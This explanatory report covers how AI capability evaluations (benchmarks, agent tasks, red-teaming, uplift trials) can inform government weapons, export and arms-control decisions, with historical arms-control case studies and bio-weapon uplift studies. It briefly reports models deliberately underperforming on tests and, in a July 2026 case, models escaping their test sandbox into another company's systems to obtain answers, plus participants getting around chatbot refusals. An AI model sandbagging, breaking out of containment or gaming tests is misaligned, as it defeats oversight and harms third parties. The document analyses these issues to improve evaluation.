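# Using AI capability evaluations in government decisions on weapons and arms control

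## What AI capability evaluations measure and which weapons decisions they can inform

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Most tested models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and computer code. They can answer questions in ordinary language, write software, and operate a computer on their own when connected to its tools. Some of these skills are relevant to weapons. A model that helps a student with laboratory methods might also help someone make a biological or chemical agent. A model that finds faults in software can also help an intruder find them. Armed forces have begun to use models inside weapon and command systems.

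AI developers test their own models, usually before release. Independent organisations and governments also test them. The main government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US Commerce Department centre called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since. Much of this testing is unrelated to weapons. The US standards institute NIST (2026), which houses the centre, lists its automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics separately from its national security evaluations, which cover cyber, chemical and biological skills. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests.

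### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers, a type of benchmark. A computer marks multiple-choice answers directly, while a second model often marks open answers against a list of criteria. The resulting score is a repeatable measure of what a model knows, and anyone can compare it across models. It shows little about what a person could do with that knowledge, and models sometimes reach the right option by shortcuts.

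In agent tasks, testers give the model a goal and some tools and let it work alone, rather than asking it questions. UK AISI's exercise The Last Ones, for example, is a simulated network with 32 milestones leading to a final objective, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Such a task gives evidence of how far a model can get through a long series of steps without help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats practical exercises as tests of whether a model can create expert-level attacks, and question sets as tests of the breadth and depth of its security knowledge.

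In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists question a model and adapt to its answers, trying to get harmful help from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says these exercises also test safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and account checks that limit harmful use. Probing produces examples of the worst output that skilled people could obtain. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that the exercise usually stops once the harmful text appears, so it doesn't show whether a user could have carried out what the text describes, or could have found as much with a web search.

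Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model than they otherwise would. Researchers give some participants the model and others only the usual resources, such as the internet, and compare their results. These trials can take months, while new models appear much faster. Participants also work on harmless stand-in tasks, and success at a stand-in does not always predict success at the real task.

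### Elicitation and the limits of negative results

The score from any of these tests depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common methods: writing prompts that make the model break a task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, having it produce several answers and keeping the best, and building a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through planning and checking. The institute cites research that estimates the gains are equivalent to using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

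Suppose a government has said it will restrict any model that solves at least 40 of 100 network-intrusion exercises. That score is its capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has promised to act. Two teams test the same new model, allowing it one attempt at each exercise. Team A gives it a plain instruction and a small computing allowance, and it solves 12. Team B, without retraining the model, adds a command line and a file for keeping notes and allows twenty times as much computing, and it solves 57. The model would therefore be restricted if the government relied on Team B's result, but could be sold without conditions if it relied on Team A's. Neither team knows how many of the remaining 43 exercises the model would have solved if a third team had tested it.

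A model's score can rise sharply with a different scaffold, the software built around the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a published benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With a new scaffold from another research project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

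The computing allowance alone has a large effect on a model's test scores. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) on seven benchmarks, with allowances ten to a thousand times the usual ones. Scores on several benchmarks, including cyber, kept rising well past the usual cap. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the cyber result by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The leading models could complete tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours at the same success rate with 50 million. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones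 did, so a test with a fixed cap can understate each new generation's capability by more than the last.

A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may still be capable of it, because the allowance may have run out, the scaffold may have been poor, or the model may have refused. Bengio and colleagues add that models in experiments have deliberately underperformed on tests, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model, and conclude that an evaluation sets a lower bound on capability but never an upper one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how testers elicited the capability is only a claim about a test configuration.

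Evaluators need to check even successful results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, warns that models find answers online or exploit faults in the test, and tells evaluators to read the transcripts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an extreme case, in which models taking a cyber test broke out of their isolated test environment and into another company's systems to get the solutions. This made the score worthless, though the break-in itself demonstrated the skill being tested. Tests can also become too easy to measure the strongest models. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, so the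 suite could no longer measure the limit of their ability.

Negative results are useful if they are stated narrowly. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse by a given kind of attacker, provided they are better than that attacker at drawing out the model's abilities. A well-equipped government team can plausibly meet that condition for an amateur, but it may not for a hostile state, much of whose capability is secret. An official can use the finding that a particular team, with particular tools and computing power, could not get the model to perform a task, but that finding does not show that the model cannot perform it.

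### From a score to a decision

To act on an evaluation score, an official has to infer a capability from it, relate that capability to a threat model, estimate the risk, identify the options and choose one. Each step needs information that the score does not contain.

Whether a score shows a capability depends on whether the test measures the capability it is named for. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. Real tasks, however, do not come from that set. The questions may also have appeared in the model's training data. In early 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

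A threat model states who might cause harm, by what steps, and which of those steps an AI model would make easier. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this as an actor's distance to harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it supplies no centrifuges or fissile material. The explanation changes almost nothing for a lone amateur, but it might save time for a state with reactors and engineers. The same score therefore indicates different dangers depending on who uses the model, and an official has to ask which step was holding a particular actor back.

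In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues object that AI companies set thresholds for what models can do but not for the resulting risk. Their method quantifies a threat model by estimating the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage, first without AI and then with it. The weak point is the link between test scores and the steps of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used one or the other of two cyber benchmarks for every factor in its models, and acknowledges that it had no benchmark for social engineering, the deception of people to gain access.

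For biological weapons, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes one such estimate for lone attackers. It assumes that AI makes 10% more science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers to plan. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, before any countermeasures. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% for the lower figure and 0.15% to 13% for the higher. The estimate also starts from the result of a trial with people, which an official who had only a question-set score would have to guess.

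To learn which response would reduce a risk, someone has to estimate the risk again under each option. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports such estimates from 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters, for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if models also had stronger safeguards and companies that make synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. A minister can do more with a comparison of options like this than with a score, although the estimates are opinions about a hypothetical, and most participants misjudged when AI would reach a related milestone. They expected it to match a top team of virologists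 on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025.

The choice depends on the consequences of each option, who bears them, and how much error the government will accept in either direction. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that, besides asking how probable a harm is, policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that it will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. If both answers are "weak", the official does not know enough to judge the risk, and a low probability would have hidden that. Deciding beforehand what a result would mean also helps. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute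 asked forecasters, before the results of one laboratory trial were known, how each possible outcome would change their estimates of risk.

### Capability and the risk left after safeguards

A model's capability is different from the risk posed by its public version. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many biosafety evaluations test a model before developers add safeguards, and separate tests measure what harmful help it still gives afterwards. A model can score very high on the first kind of test and low on the second, so the International Network tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off. An official who mistakes a refusal for an inability, or a raw capability score for a description of the public product, may make the wrong decision.

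Which figure matters depends on who will hold the model. If the developer keeps it on its own computers and can monitor its use, the relevant figure is the risk left after safeguards, as long as the safeguards hold and nobody steals the model. For an open-weight model, capability without safeguards is the safer basis for a decision, because the trained parameters are public, anyone can run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it. Barnett and Thiergart note that publication also puts attackers in nearly the same position as evaluators. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should therefore do elicitation testing before they publish weights. It also calls restricted access a rational hedge when a developer cannot put an upper limit on what others will get a model to do.

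### The decisions at stake

Five kinds of government decision come up in connection with weapons, and they need different evidence.

To decide whether to release or restrict a model, officials need to know how capable it is under strong elicitation, how much risk remains after safeguards, and how it compares with what people can already obtain. The comparison matters because restricting a model achieves little if people can freely download an equally capable one.

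Export control concerns what a foreign buyer, often a state, could do with a model that it cannot already do. A state can pay for a great deal of computing, and its engineers can remove safeguards from a model whose parameters they hold, so officials need to know what the model can do without safeguards and with a large computing allowance. They need the same information about the buyer's own models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at the same computing allowance, and it makes sense to do this when comparing models from different countries too. For controls on computer chips, officials also need to estimate the capabilities of the models the buyer would train with the chips.

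Spending on defences, such as vaccines, software repair or the screening of genetic orders, depends on which step of an attack AI is making easier and how soon. For these decisions, the trend across several models is more useful than a single result. The standard of proof can reasonably be lower too, since a vaccine stockpile is useful even if the AI threat comes late. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives a method for deciding which crisis capabilities a government should hold, but states that it does not cover when to invest. Test results could trigger the investment if a government specified in advance which result would do so.

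Before a weapon that contains AI is bought or fielded, commanders need to know how it performs with ordinary operators, damaged sensors and an enemy trying to confuse it. The usual focus on best performance would mislead them, because a peak score from patient testers doesn't show this. Testers need to run repeated trials in realistic conditions, count the failures, and test the people as well as the machine. US policy requires that weapons permit "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and CSIS recommends independent tests of whether that judgment stays meaningful when AI ranks the threats and shortens the time to decide. CSIS also recommends that agencies buying frontier systems require repeated evaluation, since performance changes after purchase.

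Governments negotiating a treaty need evidence that other governments will accept, and some idea of whether anyone could check compliance. A company's score on a secret test provides neither. Shared methods would help, but neither China nor Russia belongs to the International Network. There is still some common ground. The advisory panel for Bengio and colleagues includes a Chinese nominee. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a method from Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI, judges risk by a model's capability, the likely threat source and the surrounding conditions, much as Western threat models do. Negotiators would still have to agree on the tests themselves and on how much each side may see of the other's models.

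## How technical assessments shaped arms control before AI, 1958 to the 1990s

When the United States and the Soviet Union considered a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s, they first had to agree on what instruments could detect. Their scientists settled on an answer in seven weeks, but new data undermined it within months. A decade later, US officials had technical advice when they decided to put several warheads on one missile, but it had little effect on the decision. A law that from 1975 required officials to state in writing how new weapons would affect arms control also made little difference to what the government did.

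### The Conference of Experts and the test ban, 1958 to 1963

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere had created pressure for a test ban. Instruments could detect explosions in the air or the sea fairly easily, but they could detect a deep underground explosion from a distance only by its seismic waves, and earthquakes produce seismic waves too. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, Richards and Zavales (1996) stress how little anyone knew about the waves from underground explosions. When the Conference of Experts met in Geneva on 1 July 1958, the only data came from one US test, Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT).

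Eight countries sent delegates, but *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account by Scoville, describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the West and the Soviet Union. The two sides disagreed about its purpose. President Eisenhower had called technical studies "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet Union therefore sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists, while the United States sent scientists and three junior State Department observers.

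The experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground up at every station, whereas an earthquake should move it down at some of them. This "first motion" has to stand out from background noise at several stations, so a network needs more stations to identify smaller explosions.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismographs. He expected this network to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, and on 21 August the conference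 recommended a system based on his plan. According to the experts' report, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (December 1958), 20 to 100 earthquakes a year in continental areas could pass for a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that remained unidentified, but the experts left open whether a country could veto an inspection.

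Formal negotiations began on 31 October. That month the United States had carried out the Hardtack II tests in Nevada, and two of the eight underground explosions gave usable seismic records. The strongest signals were only about 60% as large as the Rainier data had suggested, and the first motion was harder to read. A weaker signal makes an explosion resemble a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so US seismologists now thought that perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes matched a given explosion. They also thought the network would reach 90% identification only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

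According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, senior US officials agreed at the end of December that the data obliged them to reopen the question of underground tests. James Fisk, who had led the US delegation in the summer, said the new figures were much more reliable than the old ones but further tests could raise or lower them. Although some reporters already had the story, the officials decided to tell the Soviet delegation first, on 5 January 1959, and the public a day later, because an earlier public announcement would cast doubt on their motives.

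A comprehensive ban was still technically possible after the revision. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, which a White House panel completed in March 1959, proposed about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. The panel thought such stations could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. But the two governments could not agree to more equipment and more inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet side refused to consider the Hardtack data because the seismometers differed from those the experts had specified. It was even angrier about a new American theory that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, and asked why a government that wanted a treaty would study how to evade one. Late in 1959 a second group of experts failed to agree on a joint statement, and each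 delegation attached its own views to the report.

By January 1963 the dispute was over how many inspections to allow in the Soviet Union each year. President Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and Khrushchev offered two or three. That summer they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

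Romney's estimates were far too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales find errors at several steps, including the number of earthquakes worldwide and the relation between an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude *m*. Romney apparently used *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*, which equates magnitude 4.75 with about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for Nevada, where the same magnitude means about 10 kilotons, and *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for the main Soviet site, where it means only 2.5. In 1960 the United States had proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union had accepted that threshold on condition that both sides also suspended smaller tests. Neither government knew that the limit would have been much stricter for Soviet tests than for American ones. Seismologists learned to compare different kinds of seismic wave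 too late for the talks, but by the early 1970s this method had let them put the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion at roughly zero a year.

Better data changed the American position somewhat. In 1962 US scientists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. This and other encouraging results led the government to ask for fewer than the roughly 20 inspections a year it had demanded. Richards and Zavales conclude that the apparent weakness of seismology did much to prevent a comprehensive ban. That seems right, though better seismology would not have removed the Soviet fear of spying or guaranteed enough votes in the US Senate.

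The experts had also dispersed after seven weeks, leaving no joint body, like the scientific board that now advises members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, to revise their figures. A Western draft treaty of August 1962 included an international commission to set technical standards, but the 1963 treaty has none. The later improvements in monitoring came largely from Project Vela, a US research programme that started in 1959, after the experts had made their recommendation. Monitoring did not reach the standard Washington had wanted in 1963 until the late 1960s.

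### Missiles with several warheads, 1968 to 1972

In the 1960s US engineers developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that share one missile but fly to separate targets. The armed forces wanted them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. MIRVs were dangerous because one missile carrying accurate ones could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which would give an advantage to whichever side fired first.

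US officials understood before the first flight tests of missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1968 that testing would make a ban much harder. A country can watch another's flight tests from a distance, but it cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile in a silo. A Pentagon memorandum at the National Security Archive warned that once a country had tested MIRVs, only very intrusive inspections could enforce a ban. The US proposal for the coming arms talks contained no limit on MIRVs. An intelligence estimate had essentially concluded that the United States could verify a test ban with its own instruments, although many people in the Pentagon doubted it.

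The tests went ahead, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened only in November 1969. Opponents of a ban then argued that the Soviet Union might already have done enough testing. Its heaviest missile, the SS-9, had flown with three warheads, and the Stimson Center quotes a Pentagon witness, Dr Foster, who told Congress in 1969 that Moscow might deploy this version without further flight tests. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon disputes this in *Why MIRV?*, saying that the SS-9 tests were forerunners of MIRVs, not tests of actual MIRVs. In a 2016 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, he adds that a senior advisory committee under John McCloy told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on further tests without inspectors on the ground, and he calls verification concerns "hardly decisive".

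The 1972 SALT agreements capped land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but limited neither MIRVs nor the total number of warheads. According to an official Department of Defense history, the ceilings were unequal because the United States led in warheads, MIRV technology and accuracy. MIRVs thus made a lower missile count acceptable to Washington. A companion treaty restricted each side to two missile defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each. That limit removed much of the original case for MIRVs, but the programme continued.

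In *A New Approach to Arms Control* (Time, 1983), Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained why the administration had not pressed for a MIRV ban. He wrote that during the Vietnam War it was reluctant to give up its only funded offensive programme that could answer the Soviet missile build-up, that it doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and that Moscow had ignored its hints about a ban. In a 2009 post on Arms Control Wonk, Krepon asks why anyone would merely hint at something so important. He prefers the account of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who wrote that the Americans did not press the subject because by 1970 they had MIRVs ready to deploy and the Soviet Union had not begun testing. Kissinger and Dobrynin were each defending their own side's conduct, but their accounts agree that Washington valued its lead.

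Better evidence on verification would probably have changed little, since Nixon's officials already had expert advice that they could monitor a test ban and chose not to seek one in time. A better forecast of Soviet progress might have mattered more. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history from the Wilson Center, argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own. An accurate forecast would have shown that the advantage was temporary. Even then, the State Department officials who favoured a ban would have had to overcome opposition from the White House and the Pentagon. Kissinger was seeking Soviet concessions on MIRVs by 1973, but the United States had already deployed them.

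### Arms control impact statements, 1975 to 1994

Members of Congress suspected that the executive branch was not fully considering how new weapons would affect arms control. Congress had created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961 to lead policy in this field. The agency began losing the chairs of interagency committees in 1969, according to *Efforts To Improve Management Practices And Increase Resources At The Arms Control And Disarmament Agency* (1984), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A law of 29 November 1975 required the executive branch to send "a complete statement" of arms control effects with its budget requests. The requirement covered all nuclear weapons programmes, other military programmes costing more than $250 million in total or $50 million a year, and any others that the National Security Council considered significant.

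An earlier bill, on which the Department of Defense (1975) commented that May, would have authorised ACDA to write such statements. The final law did not specify who would write them, and the agencies agreed that the Defense Department and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which developed nuclear warheads, would draft statements on their own programmes. ACDA did not want the job because it depended on both for information and feared that they would stop cooperating if it criticised their programmes.

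The head of the auditing office reviewed the first two years. Staats (1977), in *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement*, and a follow-up, GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978), give these details of the first three sets:

| Budget year | Sent to Congress | Main drafters | Coverage |
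|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | August 1976 | Defense Department and ERDA | 16 of about 70 qualifying programmes |
| 1978 | 18 January 1977 | National Security Council staff, from ACDA's analyses; ERDA for nuclear weapons | 26 statements, and a list of 76 programmes said to have no evident impact |
| 1979 | 13 March 1978 | ACDA, under a new procedure | About half of 300 qualifying budget items |

The first set of arms control impact statements arrived after Congress had authorised the defence budget and just before its final vote on the funding. Most of the statements were a single paragraph, mainly about the programme's benefits. The second set came much earlier in the budget cycle, but Comptroller General Elmer Staats found it hardly better. Congress's researchers thought about half of the 76 programmes on the list needed full statements. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) worked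 from the previous year's budget papers for the third set.

The statements had problems besides late delivery. The Defense Department argued that "negotiations" in the law meant only talks already in progress, so the statements ignored agreements that a new weapon might later rule out. Its officials also expected opponents to use any frank admission against the department's programmes, and one complained that Congress had asked them to shoot themselves in the foot. The spending thresholds covered routine purchases of ammunition but could miss cheap weapons with serious consequences, such as some chemical and biological ones.

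The law also made ACDA's other work harder. Defense officials who used to answer its questions by telephone began to insist on meetings, and they sometimes let its analysts read documents but not take notes. Staats compared ten of ACDA's internal analyses with the published statements and found that the internal ones contained more information but not much more analysis. Changing who wrote the statements would therefore not have been enough to fix them.

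In *Un-Repeal* (2022), Koplow calls the arms control impact statement process a "conspicuous failure" that hardly ever changed an outcome. He contrasts it with the environmental impact statements on which Congress had modelled it, which became routine and spread around the world. Enforcement probably explains part of the difference. People regularly sue over inadequate environmental statements, but the arms control law barred courts from compelling compliance. Koplow nonetheless favours reviving arms control impact statements in a modified form.

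Congress repealed the requirement on 30 April 1994, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. In a Senate speech, *ACDA's Troubled Past and Future*, Hatch (1994) had complained that the same bill would preserve and expand ACDA, so Congress was not trying to weaken the agency. One duty from the 1975 law survives. A government agency that proposes a qualifying programme must give full and timely information about it, now to the Secretary of State. The duty was extended in 1978 and also covers "technology with potential military application" if the agency or the Secretary believes it may significantly affect arms control.

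## Tests of AI help with biological and chemical weapons, 2022 to 2025

The evidence that AI might help people make chemical or biological weapons began with one experiment on a drug-design model in 2022. Researchers then turned to chatbots, first questioning them and later comparing people who had a chatbot with people who did not. Two trials in early 2024 found no statistically significant benefit from having one. By July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model even though they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Neither company had proof that it would.

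### Demonstrations in 2022 and 2023

Fabio Urbina and colleagues normally used their model to propose molecules for new drugs, and it gave lower scores to those likely to be poisonous. In an experiment, they changed the scoring to favour predicted toxicity. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer-drug design, reports that the model then proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity. The researchers synthesised none of them and withheld the operational details.

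The experiment showed how easily someone who already had such a model could redirect it. Because the toxicity figures were only predictions, it did not show that the new molecules were poisonous. It also did not show that a chemist could make them, and a list of candidates is of little use to anyone without a laboratory and the training to work in it.

Chatbots raised a wider concern because anyone can use them. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box to a White House briefing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Dance's New York Times article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, adds that Kevin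 Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, prepared the demonstration with ChatGPT and a colleague carried it to the meeting.

The box made the danger easy for officials to grasp, but it was limited evidence. Esvelt is an expert who could ask good questions and recognise a correct answer. Nobody tested whether a novice could have done the same, or whether Esvelt could have found the information as quickly with a search engine.

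Rocco Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing models for Anthropic and other developers since February 2023, and he summarised the results for a Senate forum that December (Casagrande 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*). His team wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would need and put each one to the models at least ten times, because a model's answers vary. The models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always.

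The "at least sometimes" standard is easy to meet, because a model that is right 30% of the time has a 97% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A novice, unlike an expert, may not be able to pick out the one good answer. Casagrande's comparison over time was more informative. His team asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of the models that simulated performance from several months or a year earlier, and these versions did significantly worse. He told the senators that a study a year earlier would probably have found the risk low, and that a study a year later might find models that could truly aid misuse.

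Casagrande also acknowledged that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison between people with and without a model. RAND, a US research organisation, had run a small one with his firm's help. He said it had found, preliminarily, that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the scientific side. The published study reached a less alarming conclusion.

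### Two trials with people, early 2024

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organised 12 teams of three researchers. Each team played attackers in one of four scenarios, such as one about a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, each a different one. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work on it for up to 80 hours. Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

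The study combined the biological score *b* and the operational score *o* into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean, √(*b* × *o*). This penalises plans with uneven scores. A plan that scored 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would be 5.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not assist with planning a biological attack.

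That conclusion is stronger than 12 teams can support. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, and a gain that large would have been worth knowing about. Who was on a team also seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios. Two had little experience of biology or chatbots, and they produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans. The third, whose members were skilled at getting past a chatbot's refusals, produced the best plan, but according to its chat logs the biology came mainly from academic papers. Fewer experts judged that plan, and it was not included in the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

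The chatbots also had their safeguards on. One of them refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The results are therefore better evidence of how much those products helped than of what the underlying models could do. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. The study did not cover laboratory work, which the researchers expected to be harder than planning.

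OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, reported a larger trial. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course each completed five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4.

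On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher on average than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 higher than students without it. The two groups used different versions of the model, so this difference is not good evidence that it helps experts more than students. The experts had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

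Neither gain was statistically significant under the test that OpenAI chose. The researchers compared the groups on many combinations of task and measure. At the usual 5% level, about one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if they had tested only total accuracy. The correction is a standard way to avoid false alarms, but in an early warning system a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI also raised this objection to relying on significance tests.

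The trial probably understated how much GPT-4 could help, since the model had no browsing or data-analysis tools and each participant had at most five hours. It may also have overstated the practical value of that help. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, and thought an attacker was more likely to be held back by a lack of access to laboratories and expertise. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March, Walsh (2024) warned against treating either trial as conclusive. He saw them mainly as a chance to improve later research, which policymakers could use to reduce the risk.

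### The Virology Capabilities Test, 2025

By 2025 the models had improved a great deal, and the clearest evidence came from the Virology Capabilities Test. Chow reported in TIME that researchers at the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC consulted virologists to write the test. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. Much of this is practical knowledge that scientists usually pick up from colleagues and seldom write down.

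In the version of the test that developers commonly use, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. According to *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills*, an announcement of the results, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with the internet. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions each expert answered in their own field. Forecasters had expected AI to master this test only after 2030.

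Other benchmarks showed the same trend. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* reports results for 27 models on eight biology tests over three years. On the text-only part of the virology test, the best score rose more than fourfold, and o3 scored twice as high as the virologists.

The test compares written answers, so a model can outscore a virologist, 43.8% to 22.1%, without having the virologist's practical ability to grow a virus. To benefit from the advice, a novice would also have to describe the problem accurately and carry out the suggested fix, neither of which the test measures. The results do weaken one reassuring argument from 2023, that models know only what is in textbooks and cannot help when an experiment fails.

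The results were also late. According to the announcement, public models had outperformed the experts many months before the test could show it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had already scored above the experts' average, so the test could no longer serve as a warning threshold for the company's next model.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The company groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model met the capability threshold for level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

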